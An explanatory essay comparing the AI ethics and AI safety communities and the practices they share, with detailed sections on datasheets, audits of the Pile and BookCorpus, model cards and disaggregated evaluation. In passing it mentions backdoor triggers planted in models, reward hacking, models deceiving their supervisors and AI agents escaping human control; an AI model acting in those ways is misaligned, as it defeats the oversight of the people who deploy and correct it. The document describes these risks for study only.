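# Documentation, red-teaming and evaluation practices adopted by both AI ethics and AI safety

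## The two communities and the practices they share

A company that releases an AI model today will usually publish a document about it, and before release, it will have had people attack the model and tested it for particular kinds of harm. Researchers brought most of these practices into AI between 2018 and 2023, and two research communities with different concerns now use them. AI ethics is concerned with fairness, accountability and the social harms that AI does at present, while AI safety is concerned with loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse, and the reliability of increasingly capable systems. The two communities seldom do research together, but they share at least six practices: datasheets, model cards, system cards, red-teaming, incident databases, and the evaluation of a system together with its users and setting.

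### What each community fears

If a firm uses a language model to screen job applications, an ethics researcher would want to know whether the model marks down minority applicants and whether rejected applicants can appeal. A safety researcher would more likely ask whether the general-purpose model underneath could help somebody make a biological weapon, and whether it would deceive the people who supervise it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found the same split in the wording of 3,555 papers. Racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions are themes found almost exclusively in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) appear almost entirely in the safety papers.

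The communities also explain failure differently. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective that leads the system to pursue the wrong thing. Ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions and data behind the system, which carry old inequalities into new decisions. Safety researchers therefore turn to better training, monitoring or control of the model, while ethics researchers are as likely to ask for regulation or for the people affected by the system to have a say in its design.

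Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into everyday use (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026, *Studying People to Study AI*). AI ethics came out of older research on the social effects of algorithms and grew as deployed systems did visible damage. AI safety began with arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine more intelligent than people could end human life. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these fears into engineering problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted.

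### Where they publish and who pays them

AI ethics has two main conferences, both founded in 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Together they had published 1,775 papers by July 2025. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect their safety papers partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Many safety papers still go through peer review. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 purely safety papers at twelve computer-science conferences between 2020 and 2025, almost as many as the 2,959 purely ethics papers. But a good deal of safety work appears first, or only, as a preprint or a post on the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, usually because this is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing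 organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time for someone studying the newest models.

AI companies and non-profits do a growing share of AI safety work, while universities do a smaller part. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, about 600 of them in technical work. The estimate is based on team pages, LinkedIn and a final intuitive guess, and one commenter used the history of earlier revisions to suggest that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher. Outside the companies, much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The best known of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open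 Philanthropy), reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Governments also fund some of the work, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute among the field's grantmakers.

Ethics researchers work mostly in universities, with some in companies and independent institutes. Their largest recent philanthropic pledge came from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that committed $500 million over five years (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, 2025). The coalition made its first pooled grants, worth $8 million, in May 2026 and set aside another $10 million for an open call (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces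 More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). The pledge averages about $100 million a year, against Coefficient Giving's $351 million. The comparison is rough because Humanity AI also supports the arts, labour and education, and neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own staff.

Companies fund AI ethics too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) found that Google had sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook in two of the three. Some of the conference's participants disliked this. One warned, in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), that industry can take up parts of the research in ways that barely help the people algorithms affect and that lend the systems "a false sense of legitimacy". That worry applies directly to model cards and red-teaming, which companies have adopted with some enthusiasm.

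### The objection to the binary

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers working on AI harms criticized the letter for dwelling on speculative risks when the industry was already hurting people. The exchange drew public attention to a years-old dispute, which came to be described as one between two camps.

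Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue against dividing views on AI into two camps, partly because they find the labels misleading. People call bias a "near-term" problem, but it will be around for the foreseeable future, and failures of control, which they call "long-term", may do serious damage within a decade. "Ethics" and "safety" also overlap, since concern for future generations is an ethical position, and someone whom the police mistreat because of a biased system surely has a safety problem.

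Bristow and colleagues also argue that many people fit neither stereotype. Opinions vary on many questions, such as whether it is dangerous to release powerful models for anyone to download, or whether the concentration of power in AI companies threatens democracy, and people combine these opinions in different ways. Computer-security professionals, open-source developers and those who want AI to advance faster also take part in the debate. Researchers in the two supposed camps also agree about a lot. Both think that technology companies mostly fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and both want robust regulation. Bristow and colleagues grant that some differences are real. The deepest is probably how likely people think it is that AI agents will escape human control altogether.

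Some evidence supports their view. Roytburg and Miller classified 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in their collection with at least two papers as mixed. Their test was lenient, since it scored papers by keywords and a single paper with terms from both vocabularies was enough to make its author mixed. Bo and colleagues dropped the two labels when they surveyed 93 researchers and sorted them into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work. The definition of AI safety is also in dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to the field. On that view, a study of biased hiring software is AI safety research.

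In a July 2023 blog post, which OODA Loop reposted, the linguist Emily Bender called talk of a "schism" ahistorical because a schism requires a group that was once whole.

The objection seems right about individual people but is less persuasive about the research literature, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed about 95 percent of papers as disengaged from the other field. So "ethics" and "safety" are more useful as labels for the purpose of the work than for the people doing it. For example, a reader can tell whether a red-team exercise tested for racist output or for help with nerve agents without deciding which camp the organiser belongs to.

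### The six practices

A datasheet is a structured set of answers about why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. The idea comes from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet listing its operating limits and test results. A model card applies the idea to a trained model in a short document on its intended uses, test results and limits. Its inventors wanted the results reported as a disaggregated evaluation, which gives a separate score for each group of people or condition as well as the average.

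A system card describes a whole AI system, including the filters and other software around the model. It grew out of the model card, but the term now usually means the report on safety testing that a developer publishes when it releases a model. These reports can be more than a hundred pages long.

Red-teaming means probing a system as an adversary or a troublesome user would, to find failures before others do. Military planners in the Cold War had a "red team" play the enemy, and computer-security specialists later applied the method by breaking into networks with the owner's permission.

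An incident database is a searchable collection of events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. These databases are modeled on aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots and air-traffic controllers use it to describe near misses so that others can learn from them before there is a crash.

Sociotechnical evaluation tests a system together with the people, institutions and society that use it. It grew out of safety engineering, where industrial accidents showed that machines and their operators fail together, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape technology and live with it. It is probably the least settled of the six practices, and Bo and colleagues note that research on AI's harms still seldom involves human subjects.

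### From 2018 to 2026

- 2018: FAccT (then called FAT*) and AIES hold their first meetings. In March, Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulate the proposal for datasheets.
- 2019: Margaret Mitchell and colleagues present model cards at FAT* in January.
- 2020: The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with companies and civil-society groups as members, opens the AI Incident Database in November.
- 2022: DeepMind and Anthropic publish studies of red-teaming on language models.
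- 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 in March with a system card. In October, researchers at Google DeepMind propose a framework for sociotechnical evaluation, and President Biden signs an executive order that obliges developers of the most powerful models to report red-team results to the government.
- 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force in August.
- 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order in January. In August the EU's duties on general-purpose models begin to apply, among them adversarial testing and incident reporting for the most capable ones.
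- 2026: A California law takes effect in January that requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and to tell the state about critical safety incidents.

### Three meanings of "adopted"

"Adopted" can mean three things, and a practice can be adopted in one sense but not another, so that list doesn't necessarily show each practice spreading steadily from a paper to worldwide use.

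A research community adopts a practice when its members use it in their own studies and write papers about how to do it well. By this measure, both communities have adopted red-teaming, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's survey found work on it in each. AI ethics seems to have adopted datasheets and model cards much more than AI safety has, and the survey counts them among the auditing methods of AI ethics. Safety researchers pursue similar goals with other methods, such as the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

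A company adopts a practice when its staff carry it out as part of building or releasing a product. Companies can adopt practices that receive little research interest. For example, a developer whose employees identify with AI safety may publish a model card for every release even though the safety literature hardly discusses model cards. Company adoption is the most visible kind of adoption and the easiest to fake. Roytburg and Miller mention the criticism that it is "safetywashing" to use benchmarks and red-teaming as substitutes for the harder question of whether a system is acceptable.

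A state adopts a practice when it requires it by law, writes it into an official standard, or has its own agencies do the work. It can also reverse that decision. The federal duty to report red-team results ended when the Biden order was revoked, but the large American developers continued red-teaming, so the practice lost one kind of adoption and kept the other two.

### Four questions for comparing uses

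Two teams can fill in the same form or run the same kind of exercise and be doing quite different things. Four questions show how their work differs.

Documents about models can report tests for different kinds of harm. A model card can report that a face-analysis system makes more mistakes on women with dark skin. A system card can report a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give substantial help with serious harm such as a cyberattack. Neither result is evidence about the other harm, and a developer may have tested thoroughly for one and barely at all for the other.

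The people who do this work may be the developer's own staff, outside experts under contract, academics with no special access, or members of the public. Insiders know the system best and have the most to lose from bad news about it. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar inside the company than claims about its downsides. Outsiders don't have that problem, but they often can't see the training data or the version of the model without its filters.

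The results of these practices have different readers. A datasheet helps an engineer choose training data. An incident report may be meant for a regulator, a journalist, or another company at risk of making the same mistake. Developers never share some red-team findings, occasionally for a good reason, since publishing a method for getting weapons advice out of a model would help the wrong people. Such secrecy makes more sense for catastrophic misuse than for discrimination, because people harmed by discrimination need the evidence to complain.

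After a bad result, the developer sometimes repairs the fault or holds back the release. Several frontier developers have set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, so a worrying test score is supposed to trigger a definite response. A poor score for one group of users in a model card usually triggers nothing by itself. Somebody has to read the card, decide that the gap matters, and have the power to refuse the model.

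## Writing a datasheet for a dataset

Researchers often train AI models on data that somebody else collected and that they may know very little about. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) list the questions that a datasheet should answer. They worked on the list for about two years, first trying it on two well-known datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews. They then took it to product teams at two large American technology companies and to a team of lawyers.

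### The seven groups of questions

The list of questions follows the stages of a dataset's life. The motivation questions cover why someone made the dataset, who did the work and who paid for it. The composition questions are the most numerous. The creators state what one item in the dataset is (such as a photo or a web page), how many items there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, and what errors or duplicates they contain. If the data relates to people, which for Gebru and colleagues includes any text that a person wrote, the creators also state whether a reader could identify anyone from it.

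The collection questions cover how the creators got the data, what they paid the people who gathered it, and whether an ethics board reviewed the project. They also cover whether the people in the data knew about the collection, consented to it and can withdraw their consent. The preprocessing questions cover how the creators cleaned and labelled the data and whether they kept the raw version. The uses section lists what others have done with the dataset and what it should not be used for. Distribution covers licences and other legal restrictions, and maintenance covers who corrects errors and what happens to old versions.

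Creators should read the composition and collection questions before they gather any data, because thinking about consent, for example, may change how they collect it. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the form for much the same reason.

The trials led Gebru and colleagues to reword questions that invited a yes or no answer. They also dropped a separate section on legal and ethical matters, because product teams were more likely to answer such questions when they came up at the relevant stage of the work. After the lawyers' comments, they swapped questions about regulatory compliance for factual ones, so that an engineer doesn't have to judge whether the company has broken the law.

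### Frank answers and evasive ones

The Pile is an 825-gibibyte collection of text from 22 sources. Volunteers at EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, put it together in 2020. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) openly state that Books3, a component with 196,640 books from a private file-sharing site, consists almost entirely of copyrighted works. They also disclose that nobody notified the people whose writing is in the Pile, and that there was no formal ethics review because EleutherAI had no review board. These are good answers because readers can act on them. For example, a company worried about copyright can use EleutherAI's code to build a version without Books3.

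Other answers are much worse. Biderman and colleagues answer "Not applicable" when asked whether a reader could identify individuals, although the Pile includes 517,401 emails between Enron employees. When asked whether the data identifies groups by age or gender, they repeat the same sentence for eight of the 22 sources, saying that they expect it does but don't know to what extent. Two answers still contain the placeholder "[date]".

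Admitting ignorance in a datasheet can be acceptable. Gebru and colleagues did so in their sample datasheet, and nobody could read the Pile's 211 million documents to check them for personal details. "Not applicable" is a worse answer because it suggests there is nothing to look for. The Pile's datasheet also follows an older layout, which puts legal and ethical questions in a separate section at the end. Many of its barest answers are in that section, as Gebru and colleagues' experience with product teams would lead one to expect.

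### What the questions exposed in BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books that researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT scraped from the ebook site Smashwords in about 2014. Google used it to train the influential language model BERT, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. Its creators described it in one short paragraph and six summary statistics. Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote the missing datasheet about seven years later, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. They borrowed the term "documentation debt" from earlier critics and use it for what builds up when many people use a dataset that hardly anyone has described.

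| Question | What Bandy and Vincent found |
|---|---|
| How many items are there? | 7,185 different books, where the creators had reported 11,038 |
| Is anything missing? | 98 files are empty, and 655 fall below the 20,000-word minimum that the creators had set |
| Is it a representative sample? | It holds about 2 percent of Smashwords, and 26 percent of it is romance, against 16 percent of the site in 2021 |
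| Are there errors or noise? | One copyright notice, which tells readers who haven't bought the book to go and buy it, appears 788 times |
| Could a reader identify anyone? | Probably, since many authors give an email address |
| Did the authors consent? | No |

Bandy and Vincent found most of this by counting. They looked for repeated file names, then used a standard program to compare the files, and found that 2,930 books appeared more than once, six of them five times. Repeated text is a known problem in training language models, and the makers of newer datasets take care to remove it. Bandy and Vincent also matched 2,680 of the books to current listings on Smashwords and found that 406 were no longer free. Presumably any of the teams that trained models on BookCorpus could have counted the files too.

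Bandy and Vincent can't be sure that they analyzed the same version of BookCorpus that Google and OpenAI used. The creators had stopped distributing the dataset, and Bandy and Vincent got their copy through a security hole in the creators' website. Its word count matches the published figure exactly. They describe much of their analysis as surface-level. They also estimate that about 3,490 authors wrote the books, but they mistakenly used 7,815 books in the calculation instead of 7,185, and the correct result is about 3,210.

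### Data statements and Data Cards

In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, a format for documenting whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it. The format has no direct question about ethics, but Bender and Friedman expected that a reader who knew whose speech was in the data could work out the likely effects. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman revised the format in *Data Statements* (2024) after comparing it with datasheets. EleutherAI decided to write both a datasheet and a data statement for its own dataset because, according to *The Pile* (2021), datasheets are general-purpose and more widely used, while data statements suit language data.

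Google's Data Cards are more flexible because a team can add or leave out blocks to suit its dataset. Their designers thought of them as boundary objects, which groups with different aims can all use. The Partnership on AI's ABOUT ML project has tried to develop industry-wide guidance that brings together formats such as datasheets, model cards and IBM's similar "factsheets". People at an ABOUT ML workshop in April 2019 also commented on the datasheet questions.

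Many documentation forms are available. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies that proposed one. About 41 percent of the forms were for data and 37 percent for models, and people had to fill in 78 percent of the forms by hand.

### Whether datasheets help engineers notice problems

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Boyd tested datasheets on 23 machine-learning engineers, in a study she also published as a paper in 2021. Their task had several ethical problems built in. In the scenario, a jewellery chain wanted software to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Of the 171 sample photographs, 71 percent showed men and 89 percent showed white people. Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random, and recorded all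 23 thinking aloud for about 25 minutes.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before Boyd asked any questions, compared with four of the 12 without one. This difference could easily be due to chance, because random assignment would produce a split at least this uneven about 22 percent of the time even if datasheets had no effect (Fisher's exact test).

The recordings are more persuasive than the count. Four of the seven raised their first problem while they were reading the datasheet. Another engineer joked while reading the privacy answers until they reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. The answer was "No", and the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." The Pile's datasheet also answers that question with just "No", so a blunt "No" may be more useful than it seems.

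Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. None of the participants was Black. She also wrote the datasheet herself and stated in it that the photographs came mostly from white men, which a real dataset creator might not disclose. When she interviewed the engineers afterwards, all of them could name an ethical problem except the only one who had a datasheet and didn't read it, so simply asking engineers about ethical problems might work about as well as giving them a datasheet.

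Datasheets may be less useful to the people who have to write them. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who answered questions from Gebru and colleagues' list. Their usual documentation was "ad hoc and myopic". They didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, and they often had trouble working out what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* that documentation can't be very useful until a team reflects on the routines and power relations that shape its data.

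### Documenting data to keep hazardous knowledge out

The datasheet questions reflect their writers' concerns about bias, privacy and consent. The Pile includes 90 gibibytes of biomedical papers from PubMed Central, which Biderman and colleagues suggest using to test how well a model communicates medical information. No question on the form prompted them to consider whether a model could learn from the same papers how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The closest question in Gebru and colleagues' list is about uses that might cause harm, and its examples are unfair treatment, legal risk and financial loss.

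Safety researchers have since worked on this problem. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers filtered text on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons, out of the training data. The models kept their general abilities but did badly on proxy tests for knowledge of biological weapons. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore that knowledge. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. Filtering depends on knowing what the training data contains, which a datasheet is supposed to record.

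Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, also filter their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and that the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. In a datasheet, these decisions would go under preprocessing, since the composition question about missing information expressly excludes anything the creators removed on purpose.

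Detail in a datasheet can do harm, as it can in red-team findings. If a datasheet specifies exactly what the developers removed, an attacker can use it to decide what to add back. Earlier research found that retraining Evo 2 on the genomes its developers had excluded improves some of its dual-use capabilities.

### Why frontier developers prefer model cards

Frontier developers seem to publish datasheets much less often than model cards, though the evidence is patchy. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, but its technical report gave no details of how it built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has found that training data is among the things developers disclose least. Companies may keep some datasheets internal, since Microsoft, Google and IBM all tried them inside product teams.

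Lack of interest among researchers doesn't explain the difference. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) calls datasheets "commonly used", and Arnold and colleagues found slightly more forms for data than for models. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues scored the quality of documentation for 25 datasets from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they found that machine-learning researchers struggle to apply the standard principles of data curation.

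The work involved is one possible reason. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet always takes time to write and that the format works poorly for a dataset that changes constantly. Biderman and colleagues had to answer many of the questions 22 times, once for each source, and frontier developers may have far more sources than that. But these companies also write very long system cards, so they can evidently do the work when they want to.

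Copyright and trade secrecy are probably the stronger reasons for silence. A company that wrote as frankly about Books3 as EleutherAI did would be giving evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it. When a group of writers sued Meta in 2023, they relied partly on the company's own statement that it had trained a model on Books3. Developers could avoid the copyright problem by using text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), written partly by EleutherAI researchers, presents eight terabytes of such text. Developers who used it would still have a commercial reason for silence, because a rival can learn more from a description of the training data than from a table of test results. The European Union now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which leaves them less choice about what to disclose.

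### The same text, two kinds of reader

An ethics researcher could check a collection of biomedical papers for patients whom a reader could identify, while a safety researcher could check the same papers for laboratory methods that could help a terrorist. The people who built the dataset usually do this checking. Bandy and Vincent showed how much outsiders can add, but they needed a copy of the data, and people outside a frontier company are unlikely to have a copy of its data.

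Most readers of datasheets are engineers. In Arnold and colleagues' review, developers make up 61 percent of the intended audiences and end users 11 percent, so a novelist on Smashwords is unlikely to see the datasheet for a dataset that contains her book.

The two uses differ most in what happens after a bad result. A safety filter keeps the documents it flags out of the training data, but a datasheet, like a model card, has no such effect by itself. The Pile contains a newer version of BookCorpus, scraped from the same site in the same way. Biderman and colleagues' datasheet for the Pile cites Bandy and Vincent's paper, published eight months earlier, but its answer on copyright names only Books3 and two collections of academic papers, not the Smashwords books.

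## Writing a model card

A datasheet covers only the data. An engineer who wants to use someone else's model also needs to know how often it makes mistakes, and on whom. Customers of early face-recognition systems had little way of finding out. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

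*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record that a developer would release with each trained model. Older industries already tested their products on different groups of people. Crash-test dummies with a typical woman's build came into use only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical-trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

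### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues filled in their own template for two models. One was a smile detector, which classifies photographs of faces as smiling or not smiling.

| Section | What the developer writes | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions | A neural network from Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
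| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Fun, such as adding cartoon smiles to photographs, and describing pictures to blind people; not detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Tested for gender and age, but not for race, skin type, camera or lighting |
| Metrics | Measures of error, decision thresholds and uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95 percent confidence intervals |
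| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing it | The test portion of CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details, as far as possible | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, and steps taken to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
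| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test | Only two gender labels; a better test set would have labels for skin type and lighting |

The out-of-scope uses are probably the most useful part of a card for someone in a hurry. Mitchell and colleagues modeled them on the warning labels on food and toys, and they ask developers to think of jobs that people might wrongly expect the model to do. For example, a shop that used a smile detector to measure how content its customers are would be misusing it, because the people who labelled the detector's photographs judged only what the faces looked like.

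Under "factors", the developer lists everything that could foreseeably change the model's performance, then lists the factors the tests covered and explains any difference. Skin type was a relevant factor for the smile detector, but no public dataset of smiles had labels for it. The gender and age labels were only annotators' impressions of the photographs. Mitchell and colleagues prefer that people label themselves. Where that isn't possible, they want developers to make clear that the labels are somebody else's perception.

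The choice of metrics depends on which mistakes matter. A classifier like the smile detector usually gives each photograph a score and reports a smile if the score exceeds a decision threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false reports but more missed smiles. People can reasonably disagree about where to set it. For example, the operator of a surveillance system may care most about not missing anyone, while the people under surveillance may care most about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues, who give this example, recommend that developers report all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized. They would also like digital cards to have a slider that shows the results at other thresholds.

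The template also asks for intersectional results, meaning results for combinations of groups, such as older men. The idea comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors by Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for its factories. The judges reasoned that since it hired both women and Black people, it couldn't have discriminated against Black women. Combining groups also revealed a different kind of error in the smile detector, which missed more smiles among men as a whole, while among older men an unusually large share of the smiles it reported weren't smiles.

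Mitchell and colleagues' other example was a toxicity scorer from Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit built to help moderators find comments likely to drive people out of a discussion. The card lists fully automated moderation as out of scope. The test used artificial sentences that were identical except for a word such as "gay" or "Muslim", because real comments about some groups contain so much abuse that a fair comparison is difficult. Version 1 did badly on sentences with the words "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and version 5 treated the groups much more evenly. A card for version 1 would have been badly out of date for version 5, so Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release.

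### A worked example of disaggregated evaluation

Suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 900 younger people and 100 older people, and half of each group are smiling. These numbers are invented.

| | Younger people | Older people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Smiles missed | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| False negative rate | 4% | 8% | 4.4% |
| Not smiling | 450 | 50 | 500 |
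| Smiles wrongly reported | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 4% | 24% | 6% |
| Overall error | 4% | 16% | 5.2% |

The detector makes 52 mistakes on 1,000 people, so a developer could truthfully report an error rate of 5.2 percent. But the detector wrongly reports a smile on nearly a quarter of the older people who aren't smiling, which is six times the rate for younger people. The overall error rate stays low because only a tenth of the people in the test are older. If the test had equal numbers of older and younger people, and each group's error rate stayed the same, the overall rate would be 10 percent.

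A user of the detector sees only the smiles it reports, and might want to know what share of those reports are wrong. This share is the false discovery rate, the measure on which older men stood out in Mitchell and colleagues' test. In the invented example, 12 of the 58 smiles the detector reports among older people are wrong, or about 21 percent. For younger people the figure is 4 percent.

Small groups also make the results less certain. The 24 percent false positive rate comes from only 50 people, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 37 percent. That is still well above the rate for younger people, so the gap in false positives is very unlikely to be chance. The gap in missed smiles is much weaker evidence of a real difference. The detector missed four smiles among the older people and would have missed two at the younger group's rate, a difference that chance could easily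 explain.

This matters for deciding whether the detector is fair. The detector may or may not meet one common definition, equality of opportunity, which requires equal false negative rates across groups. It fails a stricter definition, equality of odds, which also requires equal false positive rates.

An intersectional result could be even worse. If half the older people were men, and ten of the 12 false reports were about men, the false positive rate would be 40 percent for older men and 8 percent for older women. But each rate would be based on only 25 people. The more finely a developer divides the test data, the less a reader can trust each number, unless the developer collects more photographs of the smaller groups.

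Even precise error rates don't settle whether to use the model, because the harm from a mistake depends on the use. Twelve mistakes that put pointless photographs in a holiday album wouldn't bother anyone, but they would matter a lot more if a care home used the detector to check on its residents.

### OpenAI's cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3

The template suits a model that performs one task and makes errors that people can count. A language model such as GPT-2 can continue almost any text, so it has no single false positive rate to report. OpenAI still used the template for GPT-2, which it released in stages over about nine months of 2019. It first added caveats to the README, the introductory file that comes with a piece of software, and described them as loosely inspired by the model cards paper. With the final and largest version, it published a model card based on the same paper.

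OpenAI's staff probed GPT-2 for some gender, race and religious biases and used the findings to write its model card. They didn't measure error rates for each group, and they acknowledged that the probes weren't comprehensive. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, quotes OpenAI on its own GPT-2 page. In those passages, OpenAI says it expected the main users to be AI researchers and practitioners, and thought people would probably use the model for grammar help, fiction and chatbots. It also says it didn't support any use that needs the text to be true, because models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction".

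OpenAI's announcement of the largest version of GPT-2 also dealt with misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had retrained GPT-2 on white-supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and found that it could produce propaganda for all four ideologies. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95 percent of the time, which it considered too low for the detector to be used alone. But OpenAI presented the model card specifically as part of its response to bias. The release addressed concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety, but OpenAI still used the model card, which came from AI ethics, for an AI ethics purpose.

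As it had for GPT-2, OpenAI put a model card in GPT-3's public repository, along with samples of the model's writing and statistics on the languages in its training data. Anyone could download GPT-2 and test it against its card, but OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, so readers could check the GPT-3 card only through whatever access OpenAI gave them.

### What developers fill in

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, which shows each model's README on its website under the label "Model Card". *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories that were on the site on 1 October 2022 and found cards in 32,111, or 42.8 percent. (The main text gives 44.2 percent, which doesn't match the paper's own counts.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

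It would often have been thin. Liang and colleagues used an automated keyword search to identify which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers wrote most about how they had trained the model, which they know best and which rarely reflects badly on them. When they reported test results, they tended to give one score for the whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to change. Automatic tools had written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. The shares of cards with training and environmental sections were rising, while the shares with the other sections were falling.

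More than three years later, almost every popular model had a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026, and found cards for 498 of them and fields specifically about safety for 376. This 99.6 percent can't be compared with Liang and colleagues' 42.8 percent, because they counted every model on the site, including thousands that hardly anyone used. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face still had no card.

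Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's popularity and how much its card contained about safety and other governance matters. The developer mattered far more. Meta and Google wrote a good deal about these matters, while the makers of the Chinese Qwen models wrote less. Chae and colleagues also criticize many safety sections for consisting of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or when it fails.

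Other audits give quite different numbers because they choose cards differently and score them by different standards, such as whether a mention of uses is enough to count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90 percent of 100 Hugging Face cards and out-of-scope uses in about 60 percent. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that people who manually reviewed the cards of 500 models judged 91 percent of the cards incomplete on uses and other details.

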